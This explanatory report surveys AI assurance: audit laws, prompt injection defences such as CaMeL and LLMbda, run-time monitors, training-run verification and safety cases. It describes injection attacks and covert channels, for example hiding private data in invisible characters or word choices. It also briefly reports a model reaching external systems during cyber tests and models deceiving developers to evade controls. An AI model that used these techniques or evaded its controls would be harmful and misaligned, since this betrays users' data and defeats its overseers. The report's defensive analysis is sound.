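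Article 15 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these expectations into law. High-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned data, adversarial examples and other attacks. The requirement is achievable because it does not demand a model without weaknesses, but somebody must decide what level is appropriate. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

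### What can an auditor certify?

In July 2026, Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, which Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes as the first US law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

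Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its framework (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The law therefore does not require the auditor to certify what a model has learned.

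Critics raised two objections while the bill was before the legislature. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that a representative of startups called the audits an "expensive requirement" for small companies, although the revenue threshold exempts them. TechNet, an industry group, made a better argument, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. This answers who could perform the audits, but not what standard they should use when a framework calls for judgement.

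Suppose a framework allows a company to release a model only if fewer than one in 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed in a specified test. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test properly and that one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. A month after the release, somebody finds a jailbreak that works almost every time. The audit was still correct, because the company did what it had promised, but it was not a prediction about attacks that the test did not include.

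Auditors can also make some truthful statements about learned behaviour. They can report how a named version of a model performed on particular tests and, if the tests were a random sample of the inputs that matter, give an upper limit on its failure rate. They can report that a verifier has proved a stated property for a stated set of inputs. If they had enough access, they can describe which hidden behaviours they looked for and how often their methods found deliberately planted ones. They cannot truthfully certify that a frontier model has no harmful hidden behaviour or that it will resist every attack.

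Such statements also need to identify the model precisely. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that nobody can hold a developer accountable for a model without first showing that the model is theirs. An auditor also has to show that the model they tested is the one customers use. A company that is audited annually may release several versions between audits.

From 2028, the Illinois law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Hunton notes that these incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. From 2027, the law prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. CBS News reports that the state can seek up to $3 million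 for each violation, which gives companies a reason to word their safety claims carefully.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told reporters that even the companies developing these systems seem unable to reliably predict or control their behaviour. Shaw Local reports that he regards testing and auditing as foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability. Audits can catch a developer who skips tests or hides the results.

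## What can be assured about a system that contains an unverified model?

Engineers can put firm limits on what a system does without knowing what the model inside it has learned. They surround the model with ordinary code that restricts the effects of its outputs, and then verify that code. Let $m$ be an output of the model, $a(m)$ the action that the surrounding code takes in response, and $S$ the set of acceptable actions. The claim to prove is

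$$a(m) \in S \quad \text{for every possible output } m.$$

The model's parameters do not appear in this claim, so a proof of it holds even if the model is badly trained, has a backdoor or is under an attacker's complete control. The proof also remains valid after the model is retrained.

An email assistant might read a user's mail, draft replies and send them. If a few lines of code block every message to an address outside the user's contacts, a reviewer can establish that the assistant never emails a stranger, whatever text the model produces. The messages it does send may still be inaccurate or unwise. Blocking all outgoing mail would be safer still, but the assistant could then no longer send replies for the user.

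### Permissions and isolation

Prompt injection is the main reason to want such limits. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on it, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a name field on a web page. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the outside text as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

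He advises developers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the model's input can use every tool the model can, and to limit those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. One simple rule comes from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection: while a model processes text from a person, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger cannot search the user's inbox, so the assistant should not be able to search it while reading a stranger's email.

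The rule is easy to enforce but blocks some useful requests. For example, "Reply with the information the sender is asking for" requires the stranger's text and the user's private mail at the same time. David C accepts that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

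| Design | What the surrounding code enforces | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Select a listed action, if the text is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the contents of an email that the plan already includes |
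| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only, say, yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives | Falsify data that the program passes along |
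| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

All six give up some generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models.

The guarantees also depend on well-chosen permissions. An assistant that may only find and move files could still move confidential files to a public network drive. Isolation, which confines a program to an environment with few outside connections, can fail because of a flaw in the code or a connection that somebody forgot to close. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems in August after an unreleased model reached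 external systems during internal cyber tests. Engineers can at least repair an isolation failure directly.

### CaMeL

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered.

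1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the program calls a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a set form, such as an email address.
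4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. Here the address came from an untrusted file, so unless it is already on a trusted list, the interpreter asks the user to approve the message.

Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023. Without the labels and policies, an attacker who altered the notes could replace Bob's address with his own, and the assistant would send the attacker the document. Under CaMeL, the quarantined model can still return the wrong address, but the program can't use it without permission.

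Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, messaging, banking and travel, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss can be much larger on banking tasks, where turning on the policy checks halves the share that CaMeL completes, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). When *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applied the method to groups of cooperating agents, the additional loss was mostly modest.

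A defence without such a guarantee can have similar test results. Task Shield checks at each step whether an instruction or tool call serves the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on AgentDojo, Task Shield completed 69.79% of tasks and 2.07% of attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 34 attempts, and Nasr and colleagues found that attacks designed for a particular defence do far better than standard ones. With CaMeL, by contrast, an attacker's email cannot add a step to a program that the privileged model has already written, however the email is worded.

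### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

An attacker can still falsify the information that passes through the program. If the user asks for a summary of recent mail about a project, a malicious email can make the summary wrong. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that false data can influence which of its planned branches the program takes. Security policies can block some of these attacks when a tool has a clear function, such as sending money. Such policies are hard to write for an agent that operates a computer by clicking, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

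Some tasks do not fit CaMeL's design. If the user says "do what this email asks", the steps are in the untrusted email, and the privileged model cannot plan them without reading it. The user may also paste malicious text into the request, which CaMeL treats as trusted.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Strict policies make the system ask for approval repeatedly, and users may start to approve everything without reading it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

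Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL labels secrets. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it because of secret information, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. If a variable keeps its old value only when a bank balance is high, anyone who sees that value learns that the balance is high, even though the variable isn't marked secret. Garby and colleagues also describe a leak in the code that reruns a failed program. Whether a policy blocked the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and an attacker who can cause enough reruns can recover the whole secret.

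CaMeL has no general proof that would have exposed these gaps. Garby and colleagues therefore designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including programs a model writes at run time. Roughly, this means that data with a forbidden label cannot affect the probabilities of the results an observer is allowed to see, though the observer may still learn something from whether the program finishes. Lean, a proof checker, verified the theorem, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model.

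On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. A theorem about information flow does not guarantee that every attack will fail, because a policy can permit a harmful flow. The proof also does not establish that the labels on incoming data are correct.

### A simple controller that can take over

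In physical systems, ordinary code can sometimes take control as well as refuse an action. Run-time assurance pairs a learned controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor lets the learned controller act while the system is far enough from danger, and switches to the simple one while it can still keep the system safe. Lui Sha described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

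Consider a car with a learned driving system and an emergency brake. Let $d$ be the distance to an obstacle, $v$ the speed, $A$ the greatest acceleration the car is capable of and $B$ the deceleration of the brakes. The monitor checks the car every $\Delta$ seconds. The learned system may stay in control until the next check only if

$$d > v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}A\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + A\Delta)^2}{2B}.$$

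The first two terms are the distance the car covers if the learned system accelerates as hard as possible until the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with ten checks a second, $A = 3$ and $B = 8$, the monitor has to brake when the obstacle is about 27.8 metres away. The car then stops in time even if the learned system's outputs are chosen to cause a collision.

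On a road wet enough to halve the braking force, the same car would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The proof's logic is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows. If the engineers assumed the worst road instead, the car would often brake unnecessarily. The monitor also requires the distance to the obstacle. If a trained network estimates that distance from camera images, the guarantee again depends on an unverified model.

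This approach requires a safe action that is always available. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a malware detector must either block a file or let it run.

### Vancomycert

A learned controller for drug doses shows how much a proof can cover and leave out. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They set out to prove that the concentration would never exceed a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however long treatment continued.

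In their model of the body, each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which it falls. Let $c$ be the concentration when the network chooses a dose $f(c)$, and let $K$ be the peak rise caused by one unit of the drug. The network has to satisfy

$$c + K f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

Each dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, so the drug level from earlier doses is already falling. If the condition holds at every dose, the total stays below the limit. Marabou, the network verifier, checks the condition for a whole range of patients at once. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks the argument that the condition is enough for any number of doses. Both tools are needed, because Marabou can analyze only a single decision by the network, not how the drug level in the body changes over time.

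In Sirman and colleagues' proof, Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result. The researchers also did not show that the model fits real patients. It treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. It describes a swallowed dose, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein. The researchers trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients. They did not evaluate how well it treats infections, and a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy the safety condition too.

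The formal statement has another gap. Its total includes only the doses the network has given, so any drug already in the blood affects the first decision but is left out of later calculations. The main argument would probably still hold if this drug were included, since its concentration also falls over time.

The same guarantee is available without verifying the network. A line of ordinary code could reduce any dose above $(C_{\text{safe}} - c)/K$ to that amount, and the condition would then hold for any network. Verification is still useful for showing that the network stays within the limit without this correction, but the limit on the patient's risk depends on the same few assumptions about the body either way.

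### Checking each answer

For some questions, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A system can then use a model without trusting it, as long as the model supplies evidence that a simple program can check. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit and colleagues trained models to supply such evidence when computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both.

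Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,001 and 357 is 7. The checker can easily confirm that 7 divides both, but a larger number might too. The model therefore also supplies the numbers 5 and −14, and the checker confirms that

$$5 \times 1{,}001 - 14 \times 357 = 7.$$

Any number that divides both 1,001 and 357 must divide the left-hand side, and so must divide 7. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 7, which proves the answer without anyone having to examine how the model found it.

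Under this guarantee, the checker rejects wrong answers for every input, apart from a small chance of error in methods that use randomness. But the model is only guaranteed to produce acceptable proofs on average over some distribution of inputs. An attacker who finds a difficult input can therefore make the system fail to answer, but cannot easily make it accept a wrong answer.

Software developers can use a model in the same way. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects them. Someone still has to get the specification right. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

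If an autonomous vehicle attached a proof of safety to each decision, as Hasan recommends, the proof would cover the obstacles in the vehicle's data but not any that its sensors missed. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular computation produced a particular output. A company could use one to prove that it answered a customer with the model an auditor had tested, but not that the answer was correct. Producing such proofs for large models takes a great deal of computing power.

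A checker for an email assistant can confirm that a proposed meeting does not overlap with another, but no known checker can confirm that a reply is tactful or that a summary includes everything important.

### Proofs about the training run

A buyer may also want evidence that the developer trained the model as claimed. Repeating the whole training and comparing the parameters does not work, because two runs with different random starting values end with different parameters. But a verifier who repeats a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model, using the same data, should get almost the same result.

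Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a method on this fact in *SciCheck*. The developer publishes a blueprint that fixes the data, architecture and settings, then commits to saved copies of the model during training by publishing their cryptographic fingerprint. Afterwards the verifier picks ten short segments of the training run at random and reruns them. The verifier also trains a model under the same blueprint and compares statistics from the two runs.

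If the developer faked a share $s$ of the training, the chance that $k$ random segments all miss the faked part is at most about $(1-s)^k$. With a tenth of the run faked and ten segments checked, this limit is 35%. Checking 29 segments would bring it below 5%. In the experiments, SciCheck rejected every run with poisoned labels or tampered updates. It wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs for any type of network, and it accepted between 31% and 47% of the runs in which a tenth was faked.

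An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may need to tamper with only one segment, and the verifier would catch this only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the method does not yet check whether the segments form one continuous run that ends with the submitted model. A developer could therefore commit an honest run and submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test attackers who design their records to pass the reruns.

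Checking a run takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier has to train a model too. The largest network in the experiments had about 500,000 parameters, and Gopher has 560,000 times as many. Even a perfect version of the method would show only that the training followed the blueprint. If the dataset in the blueprint contained 250 poisoned documents, a model trained as specified would learn from them, and the run would still pass the check.

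### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending proofs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their programme has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

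Vancomycert has all three on a small scale. The equations for the drug in the blood are its world model, the limit on concentration is its specification, and Marabou and Rocq together serve as the verifier.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the first two parts for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model something like the human body, or measure its current state, precisely enough to get strong guarantees about it. Writing the specification is just as difficult. Specifying that an email assistant must "cause no harm" would require a definition of harm and a model of how each recipient will react to a message.

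Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can give a range of probabilities, or be deliberately pessimistic, as the car's monitor was when it assumed the greatest possible acceleration. AI systems might also help write models and proofs that people could never produce by hand, and a small program can check such proofs whatever their source. This reply works well when a few measurable quantities determine whether the outcome is safe. It is weaker against an attacker, who can look for whatever the model omits. The confidentiality proof for seL4, for example, does not cover timing.

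So far the evidence favours the critics on general-purpose systems and the supporters on narrow ones. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, but according to the 2026 research agenda he also helped write, such proofs cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier models.

### Monitoring, updating and recovery

Where nobody can prove that attacks will fail, defenders can try to notice them early and limit the damage. NIST recommends updating guardrails, red-teaming constantly, and preparing to contain an incident and recover quickly. David C suggests recording enough about a system's inputs, outputs and tool use to recognise suspicious activity. An attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

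NIST aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. An attacker who wants money should give up sooner, once an attack costs more than it brings in. Suppose each attempt costs him $1, and one in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $5,000. He takes in $5 per attempt on average, so he will continue. If the system limits each theft to $500, he takes in only 50 cents per attempt and loses money, even though the model is no harder to fool than before.

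This calculation can go wrong when many companies use the same model. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop costs only $5 per victim if it works on 10,000 victims. NIST warns that attackers soon use a weakness found in one company's system against others. The calculation can also go wrong when the attacker is a government seeking secrets, which may not care about the cost.

Monitoring also has drawbacks for the defender. Full records of an email assistant's work contain the user's private mail, so the defender must protect them too. The records don't undo damage either. The defender can restore deleted messages if the system keeps copies, but can't make a document confidential again once an attacker has read it.

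### What can be claimed about an email assistant

Suppose a company builds its email assistant like CaMeL, with a formally verified interpreter. The assistant can send mail to the user's contacts without asking, needs approval to send it to anyone else, and keeps deleted messages for 30 days. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an attacker might want to use such an assistant to obtain private information, send messages in the user's name or hide messages from the user.

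| Claim | Best available evidence | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No message goes to someone outside the contacts without approval | Proof | The sending code, and a contact list that no attacker has altered |
| Text in an incoming email cannot add a step to the assistant's plan | Proof | The interpreter, and a harmless request from the user |
| A deleted message is recoverable for 30 days | Proof or ordinary tests | Working storage that the assistant cannot erase |
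| Fewer than one in 1,000 summaries contain a serious error | Measurement, for example 3,000 random summaries without one | Future mail like the sample, and graders who notice errors |
| Users reject harmful drafts | Measurement, with harmless imitations of such drafts | Users who are as careful on an ordinary day as in the test |
| The assistant resists known injection attacks | Measurement | Attackers who do not invent new ones |
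| Nobody is currently attacking the assistant in a new way | Monitoring | Attacks that leave recognisable traces |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | None that is sufficient | |

The proofs rule out only part of what the attacker wants. He cannot make the assistant forward the user's mail to an unknown address without approval. But if the user replies to him, a malicious email might cause the assistant to include private information in that authorised reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the information could be in characters that do not appear on the screen, so even a careful user might approve the message.

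Ordinary code can remove invisible characters, and a reviewer can prove that it removes every character on a given list. The attacker could then hide information in the choice of words. A message with 40 places where either of two words would do can carry 40 bits, enough for a 12-digit number. The company could prevent this by keeping private mail away from the model whenever it drafts a reply to an outsider, but the assistant could not then answer many ordinary questions.

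The company needs to combine these claims to decide whether to release the assistant. It could write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an assurance case arguing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. The email assistant's safety case could cite the proofs for the limits on sending and the measurements of summary quality. It would also have to justify accepting the remaining risk without assuming that the model has no hidden behaviour.

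Whether the evidence is enough can depend on the context. It might be enough for someone who uses the assistant to arrange meetings. It might not be for a finance director whose contacts include the staff who make payments, because a convincing email asking one of them to transfer money would break none of the proved limits.
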